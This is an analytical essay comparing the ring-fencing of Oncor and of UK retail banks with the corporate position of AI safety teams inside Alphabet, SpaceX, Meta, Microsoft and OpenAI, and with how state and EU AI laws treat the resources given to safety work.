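The payments were far too small to support the debt above the ring-fence. The company that received them had issued notes with interest rates of 6.875 per cent or more. At the lowest rate, interest on $7.7 billion would be about $530 million a year, more than Oncor Holdings' entire profit. A board that answered to the parent would have been under great pressure to cut investment or borrow more.

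The Texas regulators concluded that the ring-fence had kept Oncor out of the bankruptcy. They were probably right, but the case does not isolate the ring-fence's effect. Oncor had no need to file because it was profitable and paid its own debts. The creditors of the company directly above it were relying on the value of Oncor's shares and would have lost from a merger that let the generation side's creditors share in that value. No court appears to have ruled on a request to merge Oncor with the group. Oncor Holdings warned that bankruptcy courts have broad powers and that their decisions are hard to predict.

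The ratings are better evidence. Rating agencies normally hesitate to rate a subsidiary far above a parent that controls it, because the parent could strip its assets or take it into bankruptcy. S&P gave Oncor an investment-grade rating while the other side of the group was close to default, so it must have expected the separation to hold.

### Hunt and the tax savings

The parent's stake in Oncor was the main asset its creditors on that side of the group could sell, and any sale needed the Texas commission's approval. The first bidder was a consortium led by Hunt Consolidated, a Dallas company, that included some of the group's creditors. It planned to split Oncor into one company that would own the lines and another that would rent and run them. The owner would become a real estate investment trust, a type of company that pays little or no corporate income tax if it distributes its profits.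 Utility Dive reported that no utility of Oncor's size had tried this.

About $5.5 billion of borrowing would have stayed in the corporate structure after the sale. Commissioner Kenneth Anderson wrote in an August memo, quoted by TCAP, that the ring-fence "must continue and even be strengthened". The commission took that approach when it approved the plan in March 2016. A majority of the disinterested directors of the company that owned the power lines would have to agree to any dividend, merger or bankruptcy filing, as long as any material debt remained at the companies above it.

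The deal collapsed over who would benefit from the new owner's tax savings. Texas utility rates include an allowance for income tax, so customers might have kept paying for a tax that the new owner no longer owed. The savings came to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to The Texas Tribune (2016). The commission left open whether customers would get a share, and the investors refused to close on those terms, according to a commentary on JD Supra. Hunt withdrew on May 18 and asked the commission to cancel its approval.

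### Why the commission refused NextEra

NextEra Energy, the owner of Florida Power & Light, agreed to buy the stake in July 2016. It also arranged to buy out the minority owners, in a deal that valued Oncor at $18.7 billion. The Public Utility Commission of Texas rejected the deal on March 30, 2017, and explained why in its *Order* (2017) that April.

NextEra wanted to link Oncor's credit rating to its own. It planned to borrow about $7.5 billion of the $9.8 billion it needed for the main stake, which would bring its total debt to around $45 billion. Oncor's revenue would have to support about 15 per cent of that total. Moody's had warned that the new debt would exhaust NextEra's borrowing capacity at its current ratings. Lenders and rating agencies give a parent more credit for a subsidiary's cash if the parent has access to it, so NextEra asked the commission to remove two parts of the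 ring-fence. It wanted to appoint and remove all but three disinterested directors, and to end the outside shareholder's power to veto dividends and some budgets. NextEra said it would not close the deal if either protection stayed.

The commission answered that Oncor needed both a mostly independent board and directors who could veto dividends. It acknowledged NextEra's success with the Florida utility, but was concerned that NextEra's other businesses, including power generation, would expose Oncor to risks that it no longer faced. The only customer benefit that NextEra quantified was a credit of at most $3.2 million a year for four years, or roughly a dollar a year for each home and business on Oncor's network.

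NextEra also offered to fund Oncor's five-year investment plan, within limits. The commission gave this little weight because it would expect as much from any buyer, and because Oncor had invested $6 billion to $7 billion over the previous five years using its own retained earnings for the equity. RTO Insider's *Texas PUC Again Rejects NextEra's Oncor Bid* reported that the commission refused NextEra again when the company asked for a rehearing.

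### What Sempra accepted

Sempra, whose San Diego utility had proposed California's first priority condition, agreed in August 2017 to buy the stake. It negotiated a settlement with every party to the case, and all had signed by February 2018. The commission then approved the purchase on condition that Sempra and Oncor meet all their commitments.

| | NextEra, refused in 2017 | Sempra, approved in 2018 |
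|---|---|---|
| Funds for the 80 per cent stake | $9.8 billion | $9.45 billion |
| Share from new debt | About 77 per cent | About 35 per cent |
| Oncor's board | NextEra could replace all but three disinterested directors | Seven of 13 directors disinterested |
| Dividends | No veto for the outside shareholder | A majority of the disinterested directors can stop them |

Sempra paid off all the old debt at the companies between itself and Oncor and promised to keep it at zero. Sempra still owed what it had borrowed for the purchase, but it had other income to repay it. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' 2018 *Order* requires that a disinterested director have had no material relationship with Sempra or any other owner for ten years. Sempra fills two seats on Oncor's board, the outside shareholder fills two, and two go to current or former Oncor officers. Oncor's board sets its managers'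 pay, which may not depend on Sempra's results or share price, unlike pay at Silicon Valley Bank, which had depended on its parent's.

Sempra kept some control over Oncor. Its two directors on Oncor's board must both agree before the company can appoint or remove its chief executive or chief financial officer. Oncor can file for bankruptcy only with its board's agreement and Sempra's written consent, so Sempra cannot force a filing on its own.

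The order also requires Oncor, regardless of its directors' judgement, to stop paying dividends if any of the three main agencies rates its secured debt below BBB (Baa2 on Moody's scale). Dividends can resume only when the commission allows them. Moody's rated that debt Baa3 in May 2014, so this rule would have blocked the $57 million that Oncor paid two days after its parent filed for bankruptcy. Tax payments under an existing contract are exempt from both the directors' veto and the rating test.

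Angelo Thalassinos, a debt analyst quoted by Utility Dive after the NextEra decision, expected the next bid to be lower and the parent's creditors to bear the cost. Sempra's price was about $350 million below the sum NextEra had set aside, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same items. It was reasonable for the creditors to bear the cost, because they had lent to the parent after the ring-fence was in place or could have read its terms before they bought the debt, whereas Oncor's customers could not choose another network.

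### What the ring-fence does not do

Oncor's parent put no new capital into it in 2012, 2013 or 2014, and was not obliged to. Under the ring-fence, Oncor may not borrow from its owners, even in a rescue, though they can still buy new shares in it. The 2018 terms set a minimum budget of $7.5 billion for Oncor's network over five years and $35 million for cybersecurity, but Oncor, not its owners, must meet these. It can reduce the network spending if conditions outside its control change or if it judges a project imprudent. Oncor coped because it was profitable and could borrow. A ring-fenced utility that had suffered heavy losses would still have needed new capital from someone.

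The regulators could demand these terms only because a buyer needed their approval. Texas law forbids such a purchase unless the commission finds it in the public interest. If nobody had wanted to buy Oncor after 2014, the commission would have had no deal to refuse. The commission cites specific sections of the statute that let it enforce the commitments, whereas the California regulator had to ask a court to infer that power. Some terms also expire. Sempra had to keep a majority of Oncor for only five years, and Oncor had to file annual compliance reports for the same period.

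Independent directors are a weaker safeguard than the name suggests, as lenders to General Growth Properties found in 2009. The company held many of its US shopping malls in separate subsidiaries, each with its own mortgage. These subsidiaries were meant to be "bankruptcy remote", partly because they could not file for bankruptcy without the consent of independent managers. When the parent filed that April, 166 of them filed with it, although they were solvent and up to date on their debts (Levitan (2009)).

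Three lenders asked the New York bankruptcy court to dismiss some of the cases, arguing that the subsidiaries had filed too early, in bad faith and in breach of their own founding documents (Ropes & Gray, 2009). Judge Gropper (2009), in *In re General Growth Properties, Inc*, refused on August 11. The subsidiaries had mortgages that ended in one large payment, and they usually needed the parent's help to refinance them. When the parent lost its access to credit, a subsidiary that was still healthy could reasonably expect trouble later.

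The independent managers had breached no duty by agreeing to file for bankruptcy. The operating agreements required the managers to consider each subsidiary's own interests, including its creditors', but also gave them duties similar to those of a Delaware corporation's directors, as Cook-Dubin points out. As in *Anadarko*, the subsidiaries were solvent and belonged to a single group, so the managers could consider the needs of the whole group. General Growth had also replaced the independent directors shortly before the filing, according to Cox Castle's *SPE Provisions After GGP*.

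The separation protected the lenders from consolidation, though it did not prevent a voluntary bankruptcy filing. Gropper kept the subsidiaries' assets and debts separate, so each mall continued to back its own mortgage.

The Texas orders deal with part of this problem. The 2016 terms for Hunt similarly required the disinterested directors to consider only the utility's interests on major decisions, but otherwise gave them the duties of a Delaware corporation's directors. They also required the directors to take the utility's regulatory obligations into account. Sempra's terms are clearer because they require every director to act in Oncor's best interests, consistent with the ring-fence and Delaware law. A court is more likely to respect this instruction than it would be for an ordinary corporation, because Oncor is a limited liability company and Delaware lets the owners of such a company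 change its directors' duties by agreement.

Sempra also cannot replace the independent directors just before a bankruptcy. Only a committee of disinterested directors can nominate or remove them, and a majority of the disinterested directors at Oncor Holdings must approve its choices. New directors serve four-year terms that the committee can renew once. The commission must approve any change to the boards' size, composition or powers, and any purchase of the outside shareholder's stake.

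At the end of 2024, Sempra owned 80.25 per cent of Oncor and Texas Transmission still held the other 19.75 per cent, according to Oncor (2025). The ring-fence remained in force. Sempra has not gone bankrupt, so no court has yet had to decide whether Oncor's directors may consider Sempra's interests as well as Oncor's.

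## Ring-fencing of retail banks in the United Kingdom

In 2013 Parliament passed a law requiring any banking group above a certain size to put the deposits of households and small businesses into a separate company, the ring-fenced bank, and keep its investment banking outside it. Unlike Oncor's owners, who accepted a ring-fence because they needed a regulator's approval to buy the company, Britain's largest banks did not get to bargain. The Independent Commission on Banking, a panel chaired by the economist Sir John Vickers, proposed the ring-fence in 2011, after taxpayers had rescued several banks in the 2008 crisis. The rules took effect on January 1, 2019.

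### Who must ring-fence and what the fence forbids

A group must ring-fence if it has more than £35 billion of core deposits, meaning deposits from individuals and small businesses, and does a material amount of investment banking. A group above the deposit threshold can stay out of the regime if its trading assets are less than 10 per cent of its tier 1 capital. The threshold was £25 billion until February 2025. Five groups currently have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

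The ring-fenced bank takes the deposits, makes payments and provides overdrafts. It can also lend to households and companies. It may not trade in investments on its own account, with exceptions such as simple derivatives that protect customers against swings in currencies or interest rates. With some exceptions, it also may not lend to other financial institutions, because their market losses could then reach it indirectly.

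The law also requires the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, to make rules restricting what a ring-fenced bank pays its affiliates, by dividend or otherwise. The bank must deal with them at arm's length, on the terms an outsider would get. At least half of its directors, excluding the chair, must be independent non-executives, and no more than a third may be directors or employees of group companies outside the fence. Silicon Valley Bank had no comparable protections, and its policies and committees all belonged to its parent.

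A ring-fenced bank can still pay dividends to its parent if it keeps enough capital. It can also lend to the group's investment bank, but it must hold capital against the loan and stay within the usual limit on lending to a single borrower, which is a quarter of its tier 1 capital. US law similarly restricts loans to affiliates.

The parent provides much of its support before anything goes wrong. The Bank of England requires a ring-fenced bank to hold loss-absorbing resources, meaning capital and debt that the authorities can write off or convert into shares. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), the government's May review of the regime, puts the requirement at 75 to 90 per cent of what the bank would need if it stood alone. The parent normally supplies these resources by buying the bank's shares and debt, so no regulator has to extract the money in a crisis, as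 the Federal Reserve tried to do with MCorp. Ring-fencing does not oblige the parent to add more once losses have used these resources up. But the PRA can make rules that bind the parent directly, whereas California's utility regulator could bind parents only through conditions of approval.

### The growth allowance

In July 2025 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, promised to keep ring-fencing but reform it to help the economy grow. One complaint was that a growing company may need products that a ring-fenced bank cannot sell, so it has to move to the group's investment bank or to another lender. The move can cost it money. Research cited by the Treasury found that between 2010 and 2019 retail deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than wholesale funding, which is money raised in financial markets.

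The May review proposed a "New Growth Allowance". It would let a ring-fenced bank do business that the regime otherwise prohibits, up to 10 per cent of its Pillar 1 risk-weighted assets for credit risk. The Treasury estimates that this could unlock up to £80 billion of financing.

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk, then adding up the results. Regulators set capital requirements as a share of this total, so a risky loan requires more capital than a safe loan of the same size. Credit risk is the risk that borrowers will not repay. Pillar 1 of the capital rules sets minimum requirements by formula, before supervisors add anything for a particular bank. The table shows an invented ring-fenced bank with simplified risk weights.

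| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | £200 billion | 20% | £40 billion |
| Business loans | £50 billion | 100% | £50 billion |
| UK government bonds | £50 billion | 0% | £0 |
| Total | £300 billion | | £90 billion |

The details are in HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), a July consultation paper that shares the review's title. The test is:

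**Risk-weighted assets from allowance business ≤ 10% of all credit-risk-weighted assets, including those from allowance business**

If the invented bank adds £10 billion of risk-weighted assets under the allowance, its total rises to £100 billion and it reaches the limit. It could do this with £10 billion of loans weighted at 100 per cent or £20 billion weighted at 50 per cent. Market risk from the new business would count towards the limit without raising it, so a bank that used the allowance for derivatives would have slightly less room.

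The bank would measure both sides of the test every quarter and average them over three years. The Treasury wants averaging to keep the allowance from fluctuating when a bank's assets change, but it also permits a surge. Suppose the invented bank does no allowance business for nine quarters and then holds £40 billion of it, in risk-weighted terms, for three. Its average is £10 billion against an average total of £100 billion, so it passes. Yet in those last three quarters the allowance business makes up almost a third of its credit-risk-weighted assets. Other capital rules would make such a surge expensive, but a separate limit for each quarter would prevent it more reliably.

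Losses on this business would fall on the same capital that protects depositors. But the ring-fenced bank's own managers would choose the business, and its value would not depend on whether the investment bank survived.

There is little evidence yet that the allowance would produce much new lending. Ring-fenced banks can already lend to small companies and infrastructure projects. Since February 2025 they have also been able to invest up to 10 per cent of their tier 1 capital in the shares of small UK businesses, but they have made limited use of this, according to the consultation. The banks say very few investment funds met the criteria, so a broader permission may work better. The £80 billion is the most that the allowance might unlock, not a forecast. The Treasury proposes to steer the money through disclosure, with banks publishing a breakdown by sector and the proportion of clients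 served with headquarters in the UK.

### Why services can cross the fence and money cannot

On July 14, the same day as the Treasury's consultation, the PRA proposed to delete its rules on shared services. The main rule bars a ring-fenced bank from regularly receiving services such as computing or property management from an affiliate outside the fence, unless that affiliate only provides services. Another requires contracts for the services the bank needs to take deposits to remain in force if any affiliate gets into financial trouble. The rules address the danger that an investment bank might run the ring-fenced bank's computers and then fail, leaving customers unable to access their accounts even though their own bank was solvent.

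The Prudential Regulation Authority's consultation paper *CP10/26* (2026) argues that newer rules on operational continuity now cover that danger. A bank must identify its critical services and plan how to keep them running or move them to another provider. Contracts for those services must not let the supplier withdraw because the bank or an affiliate is in trouble. An affiliate that provides critical services must have access to enough liquidity to cover at least two months of its overheads. The old rule instead covers every regular service, however minor. Banks complained that it even prevented junior lawyers from working for both the ring-fenced bank and the rest of its group.

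In *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) accepts that ring-fenced banks would depend more on their affiliates and that some risk would remain, for example if the protective contracts proved unenforceable in an extreme crisis.

Some banks wanted the Treasury to take a similar approach to funding and let a ring-fenced bank finance the group's investment bank without holding capital against the risk. They said that their ring-fenced banks had surplus cash, that smaller competitors below the threshold were free to use deposits for investment banking, and that cheap funding from the ring-fenced bank would help the investment bank when markets were volatile. Other banks worried that this would weaken depositors' confidence in the regime. The Treasury refused because it concluded that sharing money would make the two sides more dependent on each other and make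 it harder to keep core services running if one failed.

The different treatment makes sense because a contract can protect a service much better than a loan. If the investment bank fails, a well-drafted contract can keep its computer centre working for the ring-fenced bank as long as the ring-fenced bank pays its bills, and another company can eventually take over the work, but no contract can make a failed borrower repay. If a ring-fenced bank with capital of £13 billion has lent its investment bank £3 billion and recovers 40 per cent, it loses £1.8 billion of that capital, and its depositors are less safe even though the computers still work.

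The banks' point about volatile markets works against them, because an investment bank is most likely to fail when markets are volatile. The Federal Reserve ran the same risk in 2008 when it granted exemptions for lending to affiliates.

The distinction is less clear in practice because affiliates charge for services. If the ring-fenced bank buys more from the rest of the group, it will pay more internal bills, which its affiliates could inflate. The PRA therefore proposes to keep its arm's-length rules, which require appropriate prices. It also warns in draft guidance that permission to share a service does not automatically extend to financial transactions. Someone will still have to check the prices, which is hard for head-office services.

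The Treasury also proposes letting trustees transfer a surplus from the ring-fenced bank's defined benefit pension scheme, which promises members a set pension, to a defined contribution scheme outside the ring-fence, where the pension depends on the money paid in. Both schemes must belong to the same trust, and the transfer must leave the ring-fenced bank with no further obligations. The bank does not own the surplus, but it could have benefited from it. A 2026 law makes it easier for trustees to share surpluses with employers.

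### What the fence costs

The shared services rules are probably a small part of the cost of ring-fencing. The banks gave the PRA no figures, so it started from the Treasury's 2013 estimate that the whole regime would cost £400 million to £1.2 billion a year to operate, or about £560 million to £1.7 billion in today's prices. It attributed 5 to 10 per cent of that to the services rules:

- 5% × £560 million = £28 million
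- 10% × £1.7 billion = £170 million

Deleting the rules would therefore save £28 million to £170 million a year, or 0.1 to 0.7 per cent of the ring-fenced banks' administrative expenses. The PRA expects the saving to be near the bottom of that range. In March 2022 an independent review led by Sir Keith Skeoch put the regime's operating cost at about £0.5 billion a year, and the same percentages of that figure in today's prices give £29 million to £57 million. The estimate leaves out the one-off cost of reorganising. The law firm Linklaters, in *PRA Proposes Deletion of Shared Services Rules*, calls the change the most operationally significant reform since the regime began, which may be true of how the banks organise their work, although the savings would be modest.

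Critics cite a higher figure for the regime as a whole. In a House of Lords debate on July 8, 2026 (Hansard's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)), the Conservative opposition said that the Skeoch review had put the cost at around £1.5 billion a year. Besides running costs, this figure includes the higher cost of capital and lending outside the fence, where the group cannot use its retail deposits. Including these costs probably explains most of the gap.

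Whether that part is a cost to the country is debatable. An investment bank that replaced £50 billion of market funding with retail deposits costing 0.7 percentage points less would save £350 million a year. But retail deposits are cheap partly because a public scheme insures them. The ring-fence stops banking groups from using these deposits to finance their trading, so some of the lost saving is a subsidy that Parliament meant to withhold. The banks' customers may still pay more for credit as a result.

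### Whether newer rules have made the fence redundant

The case for abolishing ring-fencing relies on resolution, the procedure by which the Bank of England takes over a failing bank and keeps its essential services going without an ordinary insolvency. Shareholders and certain lenders bear the losses instead of taxpayers. The UK's resolution rules were much less developed when the Vickers commission reported in 2011. In *UK Ring-fencing Reform*, a paper from the law firm A&O Shearman, Penn (2026) argues that resolution and the newer rules on capital, liquidity and loss-absorbing debt have largely achieved the aims of ring-fencing, which now diverts investment and puts UK banks at a disadvantage abroad. He proposes revising the regime to keep its remaining benefits rather than abolishing it.

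The Conservatives go further and have promised to repeal the regime. They told the Lords that other major financial centres manage without UK-style ring-fencing. They also cited the Skeoch review's finding that progress in ending "too big to fail", the expectation that governments will always rescue the largest banks, was due to the resolution rules, not ring-fencing.

The same review, which a Conservative government had commissioned, nevertheless recommended keeping ring-fencing. It found that ring-fencing had made the major retail banks more resilient and easier to supervise. The Treasury adds that it also helps with resolution, because the retail bank would already be simpler and separate from the trading business. In a merged group, the authorities would have to separate the two during the crisis.

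The argument is hard to settle from experience, because none of the five groups has failed since 2019 and the Bank of England has never used its resolution powers on a bank of their size. Both sides are therefore comparing untested plans. Those who would abolish ring-fencing have a good case where two sets of rules require nearly the same thing, as with service contracts. Their case is weaker on lending within the group. Limits on that lending reduce the ring-fenced bank's losses before it gets into trouble, whereas resolution applies only when a bank is failing or likely to fail. Resolution also needs resources in the right company, and unrestricted lending to the rest of the group could leave the retail bank holding claims on an insolvent affiliate.

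### The legislation in late 2026

The Financial Services and Markets Bill would keep ring-fencing but give the PRA more freedom over it. The PRA must currently make rules on a detailed list of subjects. Stockwood (2026), the minister responsible for the bill in the Lords, explains in the letter *Financial Services and Markets Bill* that the PRA would no longer need a ring-fencing rule where other rules already achieve the same result. The bill would also require the PRA to plan for an affiliate's "failure" instead of its "insolvency", since an affiliate in resolution might never become legally insolvent.

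This could affect the limits on money as well as services. The government has refused to relax those limits, but the PRA might later decide that other rules make some of them unnecessary. The Treasury says that the core of the regime will stay in legislation and that Parliament will have to approve any transfer of detailed rules to the PRA.

The bill has passed the Lords. MPs gave it a second reading on November 10, according to RUSI's *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?* (2026), a think tank's commentary on another part of the bill. It was at the Commons committee stage on November 27, according to the official progress page, UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The government may also loosen the capital rules that apply alongside the fence. On October 28 the new Chancellor, John Healey, asked the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee for further proposals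 on overlapping capital requirements, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026).

The consultations on the growth allowance and the services rules closed in September and October. The government plans to bring in the allowance through secondary legislation in 2027, once the bill becomes law, and the PRA intends to finalise its changes that year. Until then, the five groups must keep to the existing limits on services and money.

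## Safety work inside AI groups and what the law asks of their parents

Oncor and Britain's ring-fenced banks are companies with their own boards and accounts, so a regulator can see when money leaves them. Safety work at an AI developer is harder to locate. It happens in safety-relevant units, meaning research laboratories, teams that test models for dangerous abilities, and committees that review releases. At Alphabet, SpaceX, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop advanced models alongside other businesses, these units are mostly departments that the group's managers can merge, shrink or close.

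### Where the safety units sit

| Group | Where it develops its models | Separate company? | Who controls the shareholders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind | Part of Google, though its London core is a UK company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half between them |
| SpaceX | Its AI segment, formerly xAI | Elon Musk announced the end of the separate company in May 2026 | Musk, about 82 per cent |
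| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs | No | Mark Zuckerberg, about 60 per cent |
| Microsoft | Microsoft AI | No | No single shareholder |

The Alphabet and Meta figures come from the companies' filings in 2025, and the SpaceX figure from its 2026 prospectus.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, lost its independence within months. It bought the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, then acquired xAI under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), signed on January 31. On May 6 Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). The legal shell apparently lasted a little longer, since SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still defined xAI as X.AI Holdings LLC on June 1. The business took the name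 SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. Musk has since said that it will become SpaceXSI.

Musk can overrule anyone in SpaceX's AI segment. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) says that he would hold about 82.4 per cent of the votes after the listing, enough to choose the whole board. He is also chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some governance rules, including the requirement for a majority of independent directors, and SpaceX said it intended to use such exemptions. By contrast, seven of Oncor's 13 directors must be disinterested.

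The group also decides how much money and computing power the AI segment gets. In the second quarter of 2026 the segment accounted for $15.83 billion of SpaceX's $18.37 billion in capital spending, while the Starlink satellite business made most of the profit, SiliconANGLE reported. SpaceX warned investors that it would have to choose between using its computing power and selling it. It already sells computing power to Anthropic, a rival developer. SpaceX listed cybersecurity and data governance among the matters that complicate such choices, but not safety research. Elsewhere it said that it devotes "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its AI, but it gave no figure for testing.

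Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind went on publishing its own accounts as a UK company. A subsidiary can publish separate accounts and still have little independence from its group, as DeepMind's show. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and another company in the group wrote off about £1.1 billion that it had lent DeepMind. A year later DeepMind reported a profit because its revenue had tripled to £826 million. That revenue came from selling research to the rest of Alphabet, Google's parent, so the group could decide whether its laboratory made money.

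In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Alphabet now reports the cost of developing its general models as a group expense instead of charging it to one business, and it publishes no separate figure for safety. In April 2025 Google DeepMind described two internal safety bodies. One reviews projects against the company's principles. The other, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures, so executives who answer to Alphabet decide whether to adopt them.

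Meta's and Microsoft's AI laboratories are divisions with no legal existence of their own. Meta gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and cut about 600 jobs there that October. Microsoft set up Microsoft AI in 2024. Under a framework Microsoft published in February 2025, its executive officers or their delegates decide whether to release a model its testers consider high-risk.

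In all four groups, money tends to flow from the parent to the laboratory, the opposite of upstreaming. A utility's parent can leave it short of money by taking dividends, but an AI group can leave its safety work short of resources while spending more on AI than ever. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power and its safety team uses 5 of them. The parent then provides another 300 units, all for training and selling new products. The laboratory now has four times the computing power, but the safety team's share has dropped from 5 per cent to 1.25 per cent. A rule about the laboratory's capital or dividends would not cover this change.

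### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

DeepMind's founders saw the danger of depending on a parent, so they obtained a promise of an ethics board when they sold the company. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a confidential agreement signed before the sale would give such a board control of any artificial general intelligence (a system with broadly human abilities) that DeepMind created.

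The founders wanted more than this. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, possibly one used by nonprofits, because its leaders thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff that spring. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. DeepMind merged with Google Brain two years later.

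DeepMind's directors could ask Google for independence but could not force it to agree. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, and under English law the directors of a solvent company must generally run it for the benefit of its shareholders. Google also did not need any AI regulator's permission to buy DeepMind or merge it with another laboratory. Texas got a ring-fence around Oncor because buyers could not complete a purchase without the state's consent, but no authority had that power over DeepMind.

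If the report was accurate, the confidential agreement would have helped only once artificial general intelligence existed, and the parties could have argued for years about whether it did. If the right to sue belonged to DeepMind, it would also have been doubtful that anyone would enforce the agreement, because Google could replace DeepMind's directors. PG&E's Californian utility gave up a possible claim against its own parent.

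### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a much more specific promise on July 5, 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team was led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power) to this work over four years.

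Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

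The wording would have made the promise hard to enforce even if somebody had the right to try. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the team could expect 20, but it was unclear whether that meant 20 every year, 5 a year, or 20 in the last year. Fortune's sources disagreed on how to calculate it. The promise also covered only compute secured by the date of the announcement, so if OpenAI's total had then grown tenfold, 20 units would have been 2 per cent of it. The bankruptcy judge in the Colonial case refused to enforce a promise of support partly because it was similarly vague.

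OpenAI had also made the promise in an announcement, not a contract, and no regulator had asked for it or could order OpenAI to keep it. Staff who joined because of the promise might have sued, but they would have had to prove that it was definite and that they lost something by relying on it, and a court would probably have awarded them money instead of computers for the team. Overland Park's one-paragraph statement about its bank was no more formal, but it had legal force because a federal statute covered "any commitment" made to a bank regulator. No such statute covered AI. OpenAI was also subject to oversight because a charity controlled it, and that oversight became important in its later agreements with California and Delaware.

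### What the state laws require

No AI law in California, New York or Illinois sets a capital requirement for a developer, limits what it may pay its parent, or requires a parent to fund safety work. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, but it lets the developer decide the amount.

| Text | Main duties apply from | Whom it binds | What it requires on resources for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
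| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | The developer | Nothing directly |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | The developer | Nothing directly |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | The developer | Nothing directly |
| EU code of practice | August 2025, for companies that signed | The signatory | "Appropriate" resources, with no amount |

Under the three state laws, which developers face the heaviest duties depends on the whole corporate group. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence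 Act* (2025), which SB 53 enacted, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. A frontier developer with no revenue is therefore large if its parent sold $1 billion of advertising in the previous year.

The revenue test counts the parent's sales but puts no duty on the parent. If a subsidiary trains the model, the subsidiary has to comply. If the group has no separate laboratory, as at Meta and Microsoft, the top company is the developer, so the law binds it directly. Dissolving xAI should have the same effect at SpaceX. Having no separate laboratory makes the richest company in the group responsible, but it leaves the group without the corporate boundary that a ring-fence needs.

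A large developer in California must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must include the internal governance practices that will make sure the developer carries it out. The law does not specify how many people or computers the developer must devote to this.

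The words "comply with" turn a voluntary promise into one that the state's Attorney General can enforce. If OpenAI put its 20 per cent promise in its framework today, breaking it could cost the company up to $1 million per violation. But a developer writes its own framework and can leave such promises out. It can also change the framework later, if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose framework promises no safety budget can cut that budget without breaching the framework, as long as it still does the tests it described.

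SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report certain dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. The developer must pass the reports to its own officers and directors every quarter. The reports could reveal a shortage of staff or compute, but if the developer is a subsidiary, the parent that set its budget also chooses its directors.

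New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, including the test that adds affiliates' revenue. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. The law uses the same $500 million threshold and again counts a developer "together with" its affiliates, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections begin on January 1, 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency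 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large developers. The audit is the most useful of the state requirements for this purpose because an auditor could notice that a safety team was too small to run the tests its company had promised, although the auditor would still be checking the developer against its own promises.

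The fines are small for groups of this size. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment spent an average of $1 million on capital projects about every eight minutes. The fines also fall on the developer, as Ofwat's penalty fell on Thames Water, even if the parent decided to cut the budget.

### The European code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security requires a signatory's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. These resources include staff, money, access to information and computing power, and they must be "appropriate" for the risks that the company's models create.

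This covers what OpenAI's team said it lacked. It also makes top management responsible for the allocation, so a board could not easily claim that it knew nothing about an under-resourced safety team. The weakness is that "appropriate" sets no figure. The California Commission had a similar difficulty with "first priority", a duty that named no sum, and spent years litigating over it. A regulator could probably show that a team with no computers was short of resources, but would find it much harder to prove that 3 per cent of a company's compute was too little.

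Signing the code is voluntary. Google and Microsoft signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the EU's AI Act, but can show this in other ways. The code gives signatories an easier way to show compliance. Breaching it is not an offence in itself, so the Commission would have to find a breach of the Act.

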